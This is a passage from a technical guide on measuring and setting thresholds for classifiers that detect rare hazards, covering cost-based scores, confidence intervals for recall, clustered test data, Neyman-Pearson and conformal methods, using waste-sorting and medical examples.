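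*Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* reports a counterargument by Richardson and colleagues that the area under the ROC curve is robust to imbalance, and that the precision-recall curve penalizes decent classifiers merely because positives are rare in the test set. Zhang and Geng reply that this dependence on rarity is useful if positives are equally rare in actual use. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend the ROC area by default, because it is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on prevalence. They suggest average precision, a version of the precision-recall area, when classes are imbalanced and the focus is on the rare one.

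In much of this dispute, the two sides are addressing different questions. Like balanced accuracy, the ROC area suits comparisons between test sets with different prevalences. The precision-recall area better reflects the burden of false alarms, if hazards are as prevalent in the test set as they will be where the detector is used. Neither helps much in choosing a hazard detector, because both average over thresholds that nobody would use and neither accounts for how much harm a miss does.

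Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that if a classifier's probabilities are reliable, its ROC area equals its accuracy averaged over many different prevalences, with the threshold adjusted to each. (Their printed theorem has an extra factor of one half, which must be a mistake because the area could then never exceed 0.5.) The classifier's scores determine how much weight each prevalence gets, so two classifiers tested on the same data may have their accuracy averaged over different mixtures of prevalences, none of which the user chose.

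Their other objection is that the ROC area depends only on the order of the scores. If a classifier doubled its estimates of small risks without changing their order, the area would stay the same, but a threshold based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms would flag the wrong items. Flores and colleagues found a possible example in predictions of which intensive care patients would die in hospital. The ROC area was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, yet the predicted risks for African American patients were very poorly calibrated. The public data they used include too few African American patients to show that this holds more widely.

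The H-measure, proposed by the statistician David Hand, accounts for costs by averaging the expected cost over a range of cost ratios, using weights the user can choose. The default weights described in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* are centred on equal costs, and only about 0.03% of the weight goes to cases where a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who keeps the defaults is again treating misses and false alarms as roughly comparable.

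### Expected cost on a readable scale

The most direct solution is to write down the costs and rank classifiers by expected cost. A raw figure such as 578 is hard to interpret, however. Ferrer therefore divides it by the cost of the best constant answer, which is the cheapest result anyone could get by giving every item the same label:

scaled cost = expected cost of the classifier / expected cost of the best constant answer

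A perfect classifier scores 0. Above 1, the user would do better to ignore the classifier and always give the same answer. These are the scaled costs in the waste test for several costs of a missed battery:

| Cost of a missed battery | Best constant answer | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "ordinary" (100) | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 10 | "ordinary" (280) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 50 | "battery" (980) | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
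| 500 | "battery" (980) | 6.14 | 0.59 | 2.58 |

A is the best choice only if missing a battery is less than about 1.4 times as bad as making another error. C is best from about 1.4 to 11.5 times, and B is best from 11.5 to about 900 times. Above that, labelling every item a battery is better than using B.

A classifier with a scaled cost above 1 may still be good at telling batteries from other waste. Ferrer notes that choosing the threshold to suit the costs would always bring the scaled cost down to 1 or less. A's scaled cost of 6.14 means that its present answers are unsuitable for a plant where a missed battery costs 500, but the same program might do much better with a lower threshold for "battery".

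With two classes, the scaled cost depends on the costs and the prevalence only through one number,

α = (p × c_miss) / ((1 − p) × c_FA)

If α is at least 1, the scaled cost is α × (1 − recall) + false alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is the special case α = 1, where the scaled cost is 1 − J and always raising an alarm is as harmful as never raising one.

Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend expected cost when some confusions are worse than others, and balanced accuracy when the errors are equally severe but every class should count equally. They advise against relying on one number. A score that covers all classes can hide poor performance on one of them, so they also recommend separate scores for each class, a score that covers many thresholds and, if there aren't too many classes, the whole confusion matrix. At least 75% of their consortium of 73 experts had to agree on each part of the framework.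 It rests on that consensus rather than a test because, as they acknowledge, no method exists for measuring whether one set of scores is better than another. Ferrer was one of the 73, so the consensus isn't independent support for Ferrer.

Their guide also criticizes scaled cost. The detector with 10 hits, one miss and 100 false alarms gets 9.2, which they call too strict. That strictness comes from the chosen costs rather than the scaling, because the figure treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as equally bad, which is odd for a screening example. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad, the detector's cost is 200, the cost of never raising an alarm is 1,100, and the scaled cost is 0.18.

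The scaled cost changes with prevalence even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If only one item in 1,000 were a battery, as in household waste, calling everything a battery would no longer be attractive, and A's scaled cost at 500 would fall from 6.14 to 0.55. A reader could mistake this for an improvement in A. The formula also assigns the same cost to every false alarm. In practice, answering "battery" 1,000 times would overwhelm the people who check the alarms, so a constant answer with a calculated cost of 980 may be impossible to carry out. The result is also only as reliable as the cost matrix, which in the public competitions was often little more than a guess.

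### Net benefit

Medical researchers often use net benefit, which expresses the same trade-off in hits instead of costs. The user chooses the probability t at which acting on an alarm becomes worthwhile, and the score is

net benefit = (hits − t/(1 − t) × false alarms) / all items

At the 20% prostate biopsy threshold from an earlier section, each false alarm subtracts a quarter of a hit from the net benefit. For batteries, with a ratio of 500, it subtracts 1/500 of a hit. Per 1,000 items, the net benefit is then 18.9 batteries for B, 18.0 for calling everything a battery, 15.0 for C and 8.0 for A.

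This is easy to explain to someone who runs a plant, and Maier-Hein and colleagues add that users have to state only a risk threshold, not two separate costs. Ferrer shows that, on the same test data, net benefit is a fixed amount minus an expected cost, so both rank two-class detectors identically. Ferrer prefers the scaled cost because a value of 1 always marks the best constant answer. With net benefit, never raising an alarm always scores 0, but the user has to calculate the score for always raising one. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, 20 batteries per 1,000 items here, so values from different sites aren't comparable.

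### When the prevalence is uncertain

The choice of classifier can depend on how common the hazard will be, which a designer often doesn't know exactly. Suppose B and C keep their error rates within each class, the mix of other waste stays the same, and a missed battery costs 500. B then costs less than C if more than about one item in 2,100 is a battery, and more if batteries are rarer than that.

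Flores and colleagues propose asking experts for the lowest and highest plausible prevalence and averaging performance over that range, with the cost ratio fixed. They spread the weight evenly over the log odds. For a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, this puts half the weight below about one in 1,000, whereas spreading it evenly over prevalence would put only about 10% there. B's average cost over this range is about 133 per 1,000 items and C's is about 302, so B is the better choice for a plant that can't narrow the range further.

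That calculation keeps each classifier's answers fixed, whereas the full method of Flores and colleagues starts from its probabilities. For each prevalence in the range, the method adjusts the probabilities, applies the threshold set by the relative harm of misses and false alarms, and reweights the test items to match. It then averages a version of net benefit that adds credit for correct negatives instead of subtracting false alarms. The average has a simple formula, so nobody needs to repeat the calculation for each prevalence. Unlike the area under a curve, it gets worse if the probabilities are unreliable in the range that matters for the decision.

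The method assumes that batteries at a new site look like those in the test and only their number changes. It also assumes that whoever runs the detector knows the local prevalence and will adjust the probabilities to it. A hospital might manage this, but the user of a mushroom app would not. Flores and colleagues list uncertain prevalence during use as an open problem. Their formula covers two classes and a known cost ratio. If the ratio is uncertain too, the mathematics becomes much harder to work with, and they leave a practical version to future work.

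## How certain can a measured recall on a rare hazard be?

Classifier B caught 19 of the 20 batteries in the waste test, so its measured recall is 95%. On another 20 batteries it might have caught all of them, or only 17. The 980 other items in the test don't reduce this uncertainty, because recall is calculated from the batteries alone. Adding more ordinary items would only make the measured false alarm rate more precise.

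A confidence interval gives a range of values that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 19 catches out of 20, the exact 95% interval for recall runs from 75.1% to 99.9%. At a plant that receives 1,000 batteries a year, that range corresponds to between about one and about 249 missed batteries a year.

### How the interval is built

Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, explains the exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, for instruments such as radiation detectors. Suppose B catches each battery independently with the same probability R. The chance that it catches all 20 is R²⁰. The chance that it catches exactly 19 is 20 × R¹⁹ × (1 − R), because any one of the 20 could be the one it misses. The two ends of the interval are the values of R at which the actual result would be surprising:

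- At the lower end, catching 19 or more has a probability of only 2.5%. Solving 20R¹⁹(1 − R) + R²⁰ = 0.025 gives R = 0.751.
- At the upper end, catching 19 or fewer has a probability of only 2.5%. Solving 1 − R²⁰ = 0.025 gives R = 0.9987.

A recall of 70% lies outside the interval because a classifier with that recall would catch at least 19 of 20 batteries less than 1% of the time. The 95% means that if the plant repeated the test many times with new batteries, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall.

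Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, the measured recall plus or minus 1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n), where n is the number of hazards tested. For B this runs from 85% to 105%, which is impossible. If B had caught all 20 batteries, the interval would have had no width at all, as if 20 batteries could prove a recall of exactly 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta show that this interval contains the true value much less reliably than it promises, and that the usual advice about when it is safe is defective too. For fewer than about 20 to 40 tests, Lu recommends exact or Bayesian intervals. (Lu also covers the Wilson interval, a good approximation, but the printed formula squares a term that should not be squared, which makes the intervals too narrow.)

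More hazards narrow the interval slowly. The last column assumes that 2% of items are batteries, as in the waste test:

| Batteries caught | 95% interval for recall | Items in the whole test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 of 20 | 75.1% to 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 95 of 100 | 88.7% to 98.4% | 5,000 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 93.5% to 96.3% | 50,000 |

By Lu's planning formula, a plant needs roughly 460 hazards to measure a recall of about 95% to within two percentage points. If one item in 1,000 is a battery and the plant collects items at random, it would have to sort through about 460,000 items to find that many.

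Small tests also make it hard to rank classifiers. B missed one battery and C missed five, but only the batteries that one caught and the other missed help show which is better. In the best case for B, there are four of these and B caught them all. Two equally good classifiers would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight, so the test is weak evidence that B finds more batteries than C. The evidence that B finds more than A, which missed 12, is much stronger, because a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

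A pass mark can still let a poor detector through. Lu gives the example of an instrument that should detect at least 95% of sources. After 20 tests, the buyer rejects it only if it detects 16 or fewer, because a result that bad would be very unlikely from an instrument that met the standard. But an instrument that detects only 80% of sources would pass this test 41% of the time. The rule protects the manufacturer from unfair rejection, but protecting the people who rely on a hazard detector is usually more important. That requires evidence that recall is high enough, and 20 tests can't provide it for a 95% standard, even if the detector catches everything.

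### What a test without misses proves

Suppose a classifier catches all n hazards in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. With 20 hazards the rule gives an upper bound of 15%, and the exact figure is 13.9%. (This bound puts the whole 5% on one side. An interval with 2.5% on each side would have an upper limit of about 3.7/n.)

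To show a recall of at least 99%, the upper bound on the miss rate must be 1%. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the exact solution as 298.07, which rounds up to 299 tests without a failure. A test with 100 hazards is much less convincing than it sounds, since a classifier that misses 1% of hazards would get through it without a miss 37% of the time. If the classifier does miss something, the test has to be larger still:

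| Recall to be shown | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 hazards | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The designer should choose a row and column before the test. Someone who keeps adding hazards until the classifier passes has more than a 5% chance of approving one whose recall is too low.

A zero-miss test is also hard to pass. A classifier with a true recall of 99.5%, which comfortably meets the standard, would catch all 299 hazards only 22% of the time. One with a true recall of 99.9% would still fail about one time in four. Allowing a few misses in a larger test gives good classifiers a better chance of passing.

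The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for side effects in particular age groups. If a classifier catches all 300 batteries in a test but only 15 of them are button cells, its miss rate on button cells could still be as high as 18%. This is an upper bound, so the true rate may be lower. The same article warns that the rule can make unobserved events look more frequent than they are.

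Published recall figures rarely come with confidence intervals. *Classifier uncertainty* (2020) examined several classifiers from the literature and found published confidence intervals for only one. Another classifier in the paper missed no positive cases in its test, but the interval for its recall still ran from 89% to almost 100%.

### How a rare class makes balanced accuracy uncertain

Balanced accuracy gives every class the same weight, so it also gives full weight to the uncertainty about a class with very few items. If the items are independent, the variance of balanced accuracy over n classes is

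(1/n²) × the sum of Rᵢ(1 − Rᵢ)/Nᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of test items in class i. For B, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for accuracy. The 20 batteries are 2% of the items and contribute about half of the variance. Nearly all the rest comes from the 80 electronic items.

*Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (2018) derives an effective sample size for two classes from a worst-case bound:

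effective size = 4 × hazardous items × harmless items / all items

With 20 batteries and 980 other items, the effective size is 78, so balanced accuracy from the 1,000 items is about as uncertain as accuracy from 78. The plant can add more harmless items, but the effective size can never exceed 80, four times the number of batteries.

A Bayesian calculation gives a full distribution for balanced accuracy instead of a standard error. Brodersen and co-authors proposed it for two classes in 2010, and Carrillo, Brodersen and Castellanos (2014), in *Probabilistic performance evaluation for multiclass classification using the posterior balanced accuracy*, extended it to any number. It starts from a prior, a description of what someone believes before the test. Their prior treats every recall from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If the classifier then gets k of n items in a class right, the plausibility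 of a recall R becomes proportional to

Rᵏ(1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and its mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Each class's recall has its own distribution, called a posterior, and the posterior of balanced accuracy is the distribution of the average of these recalls. Carrillo and colleagues compute it with Fourier transforms. It is simpler to draw a random recall for each class from its Beta distribution, average the draws, and repeat this many thousands of times.

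The posterior for B's recall on batteries has a mean of 20/22, or 90.9%, and 95% of it lies between about 76% and 99%. The posterior for B's balanced accuracy has a mean of 0.870, below the measured 0.886, and runs from about 0.81 to 0.91. Most of the drop comes from batteries, because the prior pulls every recall towards 50%, most strongly where there are few items.

Equal weights suit the paper's example, a dishwashing robot that has to recognize mugs, sinks and bottles of washing-up liquid to do its job, but they are harder to defend for hazards. Carrillo and colleagues mention that the Bayesian approach can give classes different importance, so a designer could calculate the posterior distribution of expected loss from the same Beta distributions.

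The prior matters most when a classifier has missed nothing. After 20 catches out of 20, the flat prior gives an average miss rate of 4.5%. Jeffreys' prior, another common prior meant to be neutral, gives 2.4%, so the plant would expect almost twice as many fires under the flat prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends a prior based on what people actually know, for example from similar detectors. It also argues against using the upper 95% bound in later calculations as a precaution, because this can backfire: "It is better to be candid than conservative." A plant that wants to compare the cost of missed batteries with the cost of false alarms should use the whole distribution, since the upper bound would exaggerate the cost of missed batteries.

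### Test items that come in groups

All these calculations assume that the test items are independent. Suppose a mushroom classifier gets 95 of 100 photographs of death caps right, but the photographs show only 20 mushrooms, five times each, and all five errors are on the same mushroom. If the photographs were independent, the standard error of its recall would be 2.2 percentage points. But the classifier was tested on only 20 separate mushrooms and missed one of them, so its recall is less certain than that.

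Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a general method for such data. It measures how much the results vary between groups, or clusters, and makes no assumption about how similar the items within a cluster are. For recall, their variance works out as

the sum over clusters of (hits − R × hazards)² / (all hazards)²

where the hits and hazards in the bracket are those of one cluster. In the mushroom example, 19 clusters have 5 hits where 4.75 would be expected, and one has none. The standard error is 4.9 points, exactly what 19 catches out of 20 independent mushrooms would give. The other 80 photographs added nothing.

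Hong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. Each simulated test had between 25 and 200 clusters of 100 to 300 items, and they repeated each set-up 2,000 times. In the imbalanced version, 20% of items were positive and the true recall was 80%. In one variant all items in a cluster were equally similar, and in the other the similarity faded with distance, as it might in a series of measurements over time. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true recall when the similarity was strong:

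| Clusters | Equal similarity: ordinary interval | Equal similarity: cluster method | Fading similarity: ordinary interval | Fading similarity: cluster method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 33% | 87% | 89% | 94% |
| 50 | 33% | 92% | 88% | 93% |
| 100 | 32% | 94% | 89% | 95% |
| 200 | 32% | 94% | 88% | 95% |

With equal similarity, the ordinary interval misses the true recall two times out of three, and adding clusters doesn't reduce that error rate. At 50 clusters, the standard deviation of recall between tests was about five times what the ordinary formula predicts. Each test contained around 2,000 positive items, but they estimated recall only as precisely as about 76 independent items would.

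The cluster method does much worse when positives are rare. Hong and colleagues also simulated a prevalence of 1%, reporting results for F1 and the Matthews correlation. With a recall of 80%, a specificity of 90% and strong, equal similarity, their nominal 95% intervals for F1 contained the true value 41% of the time with 25 clusters and 80% with 200, probably because nearly all the positives fell into a handful of clusters. Hazards are usually distributed this way, so even a carefully calculated interval may be far too narrow.

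The method also fails if a classifier misses nothing, because the estimated variance is then zero. A cautious alternative is to apply the rule of three to the number of clusters. If a classifier has no misses on 300 photographs of 30 mushrooms, the upper bound on its miss rate would then be 3/30, or 10%, instead of 3/300, or 1%.

Accounting for clustered measurements can reverse a decision about whether a classifier is good enough. Hong and colleagues tested a small program that recognizes activities such as walking and sitting from phone sensors on 25 people, with about 350 measurements each. Its macro F1 was 0.774, and it had to beat 0.755. The standard error is 0.004 if the measurements are treated as independent, which makes the result a clear pass, but it rises to 0.020 when they are grouped by person, which leaves no convincing evidence that the program beats 0.755. Brodersen, Mathys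 and colleagues (2012) developed a Bayesian version of balanced accuracy for data grouped in this way.

Finley's data probably have the same problem. Tornadoes often come in outbreaks, so his 51 occasions with a tornado likely provide less information than 51 independent ones would.

### Errors that a larger test doesn't fix

A confidence interval for recall accounts only for sampling error. If the test hazards differ from the real ones, or the labels are wrong, a larger test narrows the interval but doesn't correct the resulting error in the estimate.

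Near-duplicates cause a further problem if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, because the classifier may recognize the item without having learned anything general about the hazard. If ten of the plant's 20 test batteries were near copies of training examples and B caught all ten, only the other ten would be evidence about new batteries. B caught nine of those, which gives an interval from 56% to 99.7%. A designer can prevent this problem by splitting the data by specimen, storm or delivery before training, so that no group is in both sets.

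Staged hazards are often easier to detect than real ones. A tester who places batteries on a conveyor belt by hand tends to leave them in plain view, while many real batteries lie under other rubbish or inside a toy. If B caught 99% of visible batteries and 60% of hidden ones, and half of the real batteries were hidden, its recall in use would be just under 80%. Lu advises spreading a limited number of tests over many possible scenarios. Measured recall can also be too low if the testers pick difficult cases, as OpenAI did for its second classifier.

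Wrong labels distort recall far more when the hazard is rare. Suppose the labellers of the waste test had wrongly marked 1% of the 980 harmless items as batteries. That would add about ten false batteries to the 20 real ones. B would correctly call most of them harmless, but each of those answers would count as a miss, so its measured recall would fall from 95% to about 66%. The same error rate among the real batteries would mislabel only 0.2 of them on average. Rechecking every apparent miss by hand is therefore worthwhile, but a designer who rechecks only the misses will correct the label errors that lower measured recall and leave those that raise it.

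Hazards that nobody finds are the most serious problem, because they never enter the calculation. If the plant's test really contained 25 batteries and both the staff and B overlooked the same five, B's recall would be 76%. In the extreme case, where staff open only the items that the classifier flags, every battery they know of is a hit, and the measured recall is 100% however many batteries the classifier misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

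The remedy is to inspect a random sample of the unflagged items. B left 928 items unflagged. If staff opened 300 of these and found no battery, then by the rule of three, the share of batteries among unflagged items would be at most 1%. That still allows about nine missed batteries against 19 hits, a recall of 67%. Unflagged items are so numerous that even a tiny share of hazards among them can mean poor recall.

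Cross-validation causes a different error. The designer divides the data into folds and tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. With 20 batteries spread at random over ten folds, each fold has a 12% chance of containing none, which leaves its recall undefined. Averaging recall over folds is unreliable even if every fold has a battery. Suppose the classifiers catch 19 of the 20. If the missed battery is alone in its fold, that fold has a recall of 0 and the average is 90%. If it shares a fold with four others, the average is 98%. Dividing the number of batteries caught across all folds by the total number of batteries gives 95% in both cases. An interval for that figure is only approximate, because the folds share training data. Hong and colleagues leave cross-validation to future work.

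### Adding hazards to the test

To estimate recall more precisely, a plant can add batteries to the test instead of waiting for them to turn up. If B caught 285 of 300 batteries, the interval for its recall would narrow to about 92–97%. The added batteries must resemble those in real waste and come from many sources, for the reasons above.

The additional hits would also raise B's precision on batteries from 26% to 84%, which is misleading because the classifier hasn't changed. Recalculating precision for the real prevalence, as in an earlier section, removes this effect and again gives 1.7% for household waste.

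*ImDrug* (2022), a benchmark for drug discovery, makes another correction by calculating precision and F1 as though all classes were equally common. Neither score then depends on the mix of classes in the test set, as long as the items within each class stay similar. B's balanced precision on batteries is 86%. Balanced precision makes it easier to compare results from different test sets, but no household bin contains equal numbers of batteries and ordinary items, so the figure is of no use to the people who check the alarms.

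The 53 false alarms among 980 harmless items are compatible with a false alarm rate of about 4% to 7%, which puts the corrected precision in household waste between 1.3% and 2.3%. Narrowing that range requires more harmless items, because adding batteries doesn't make the precision much more certain.

When a hazard is very rare, the certainty of a measured precision can depend mainly on how many harmless items were tested. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test raises no false alarms in 13,000 healthy people, its measured precision is 100%. A single false alarm would cut that to 4.9%. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 13,000 are compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 13,000, and at that rate fewer than 2% of positive results would be right.

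## How is a threshold set so that hazards are caught?

A designer can state what a threshold has to achieve in three ways:

- **Lowest cost.** Pick the threshold with the lowest expected cost.
- **Recall floor.** Fix a minimum recall, such as 95%, and pick the threshold that reaches it with the fewest false alarms.
- **Alarm budget.** Fix the number of alarms that staff can check, and catch as many hazards as possible within it.

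Suppose a waste plant tests a new classifier on 10,000 labelled items, 200 of which are lithium batteries. A missed battery is again 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | All alarms | Recall | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 60% | 40,040 |
| 0.10 | 170 | 30 | 230 | 400 | 85% | 15,230 |
| 0.05 | 184 | 16 | 416 | 600 | 92% | 8,416 |
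| 0.02 | 190 | 10 | 610 | 800 | 95% | 5,610 |
| 0.01 | 194 | 6 | 906 | 1,100 | 97% | 3,906 |
| 0.002 | 198 | 2 | 1,802 | 2,000 | 99% | 2,802 |

The lowest cost is at 0.002. A recall floor of 95% leads to 0.02, and a budget of 400 alarms leads to 0.10.

To minimize cost, the plant needs a cost ratio and probabilities it can trust. The calculation leaves out staffing, and here it would require people to check one item in five. A review, *Imbalanced classification* (2020), adds that this approach gives no explicit control over either error rate.

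A designer can set a recall floor with only labelled hazards and scores that rank items sensibly, without knowing probabilities, prevalence or how bad each kind of error is. But the designer can easily overlook how many false alarms the floor adds. Raising it from 95% to 99% in the table catches eight more batteries and adds 1,192 false alarms, or 149 per battery. This is worthwhile if a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 100 times as bad.

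An alarm budget doesn't require labels, but it lowers recall when hazards become more common. If the number of batteries tripled to 600 and the classifier caught the same share at each threshold, the plant would have to raise the threshold to 0.50 to stay within 400 alarms. Recall would drop from 85% to 60%, and missed batteries would rise from 30 to 240.

Few plants can ignore staffing limits, so the cost calculation is often most useful for judging whether the budget allows enough checks. With 600 checks instead of 400, the plant would find 14 more batteries, or one for about every 14 extra checks. If a missed battery is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the plant should hire someone to do the extra checks.

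Some designers instead pick the threshold that maximizes a score, which settles the trade-off between misses and false alarms without anyone discussing it. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues derive the best threshold for many scores in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*. For F1, it is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. In the table, the highest F1 is 0.67, at a threshold of 0.50, where the classifier misses 80 batteries. Half of 0.67 is about one third, and a threshold of one third treats a miss as only twice as bad as a false alarm.

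### Why 95% on a sample is often less on new items

If the plant raises the threshold as far as it can while still catching 190 of the 200 batteries, there is about a 58% probability that the true recall at that threshold is below 95%.

A threshold that keeps errors within a limit on a sample can exceed that limit on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this with 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 items each. On each dataset they set the threshold so that the classifier got at most 5% of the more important class wrong. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true error rate to 5%, and cross-validation did no better. The threshold depends on the scores of the few lowest-scoring hazards in the sample, which vary by chance from one sample to the next. Overfitting can't be the reason,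 because the score was a single raw measurement that needed no training.

Neyman–Pearson classification, named after two statisticians, deals with this by keeping one error rate below a limit with high probability and then making the other as low as possible. For a hazard detector the limit applies to the miss rate. The method of Tong and colleagues works with any classifier that produces scores:

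1. Set aside n labelled hazards and train the classifier on the remaining data.
2. Score the n hazards and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate α and a small risk δ of exceeding it.
4. Find the largest number m of these hazards that the classifier may miss. A classifier with a true miss rate of α must have a probability of at most δ of missing m or fewer:

 Σ (from j = 0 to m) of C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ

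5. Put the threshold at the next score up, so that exactly m of the n hazards lie below it.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. If m is 0, this is the calculation from the previous section for a test without misses, so a limit of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 hazards. (The paper swaps the next two minimums it lists. A 10% limit at 95% confidence takes 29 hazards, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence takes 45.)

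With 200 batteries, m is 4, so the plant must aim for 98% recall on the sample to be confident of 95% recall on new batteries. This requires a threshold between 0.002 and 0.01, which raises the number of false alarms from 610 to at least 906.

The false alarm rate can be much higher when the classifier is weak. Tong and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 6,365 records and only 60 cases. They suggest that forecasters who can accept a false alarm rate of up to 40% might settle for a limit of 20% on missed killings, with 90% confidence. A 40% rate would mean about 2,500 false alarms in those records.

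Label errors also increase false alarms. If staff have mislabeled some harmless items as batteries, those items tend to get the lowest scores and use up the permitted misses, so the method lowers the threshold further than necessary. Misses of real hazards still stay within the permitted limit. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes this effect and an adjustment for cases where the designer knows how often labels are wrong.

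### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee that takes fewer hazards. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for many kinds of error. For the miss rate of a hazard detector it comes down to this:

1. Take a finished classifier and n hazards that it has never seen, the calibration cases.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many of them the classifier misses.
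3. Add one imaginary hazard and count it as missed. The cautious miss rate is (misses + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Use the highest threshold at which this rate is at most α.

The probability of missing the next hazard is then at most α. If the next hazard's score were already known, one could choose the highest threshold that misses at most a share α of all n + 1 hazards. If the new hazard resembles the calibration cases, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1, so its chance of being missed is at most α. The actual procedure counts the new hazard as missed, so its threshold is never higher than this one. Lowering a threshold never causes a miss, so the same bound holds for the actual procedure.

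The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the plant might have drawn. A particular plant has one set and keeps its threshold, which may be worse than average. With 200 batteries and a limit of 5%, the approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Misses allowed in the sample | Average miss rate on new batteries | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
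| 95% recall on the sample | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 4 | 2.5% | 3% |

Conformal risk control is hardly stricter than ordinary tuning here. For a single site where a miss can kill somebody, the Neyman–Pearson guarantee is closer to what most people understand by "at least 95% recall". Conformal risk control makes more sense for a company that calibrates hundreds of sites and cares about the total number of misses across them. It can work with as few as 19 hazards at a limit of 5%.

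Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. They set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels the program missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many individual splits. A limit on pixels doesn't distinguish between missing the edge of every polyp and missing one small polyp in ten completely, and the second is much more dangerous.

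Object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find, have a similar problem. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantees to such detectors, but a guarantee about boxes can leave out objects that the detector never found. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that missed objects generally count only if the designer calibrates the confidence threshold itself. The alternative is to enlarge the boxes until they cover the missed objects, which can't work on an image without any boxes. A study of railway signals used this alternative, and two of three detectors could not meet the required limit.

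*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) avoids the problem by controlling the alarm's miss rate over whole camera images. This is closer to what a building owner needs, since one alarm is enough even if the detector finds only half of the flames.

Limiting misses does not limit false alarms, which depend on how well the classifier separates the classes. Training can reduce them. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) fine-tuned a polyp model to account for the later calibration, which reduced the false positive rate by 23–42% on average, depending on the miss rate allowed.

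### When the probabilities are wrong

Both methods work even if the classifier's scores are not real probabilities. The cost formula needs accurate probabilities because it compares them with a fixed number. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.1% to items of which 1% are batteries, a threshold of 0.2% lets all these items through, including the batteries.

Calibration matters mainly around the threshold. Flores and colleagues note that decisions can be optimal even if the probabilities are wrong elsewhere. For the plant, it is enough that batteries make up more than one in 500 of the items scoring above 0.002 and fewer than one in 500 of those scoring below it. Confusing a 60% probability with a 90% one does no harm, since the alarm sounds either way.

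A low threshold is hard to check. In the plant's data, 900 items score between 0.002 and 0.01, and four of them are batteries. The true share of batteries in this range could be from about 0.1% to 1.1%, so even 10,000 labelled items can't confirm that these 900 should trigger an alarm.

Another method is to try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* does this with the German bank loan data from an earlier section, in which a default costs 5 and a wrong refusal costs 1. The default threshold of 0.5 led to a total cost of 232 on the test data. Refusing all 250 applicants would have cost 175. The search found a threshold of 0.02, which reduced the cost to 134.

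By the formula, the threshold should have been 1/6, or about 0.17 (the page says 1/5). The large difference suggests that the classifier greatly underestimated the probability of default for many bad customers. It used gradient boosting, which tends to be overconfident. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that gradient boosting's estimates differed from observed frequencies by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for random forests.

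A threshold search must not use the data that trained the classifier. In a scikit-learn test that did so, the classifier appeared to make almost no errors at nearly every threshold over a wide range, and the search selected 0.28.

Designers can also correct the classifier's probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. Both require held-out data with enough hazards near the threshold.

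### Class weights and resampling

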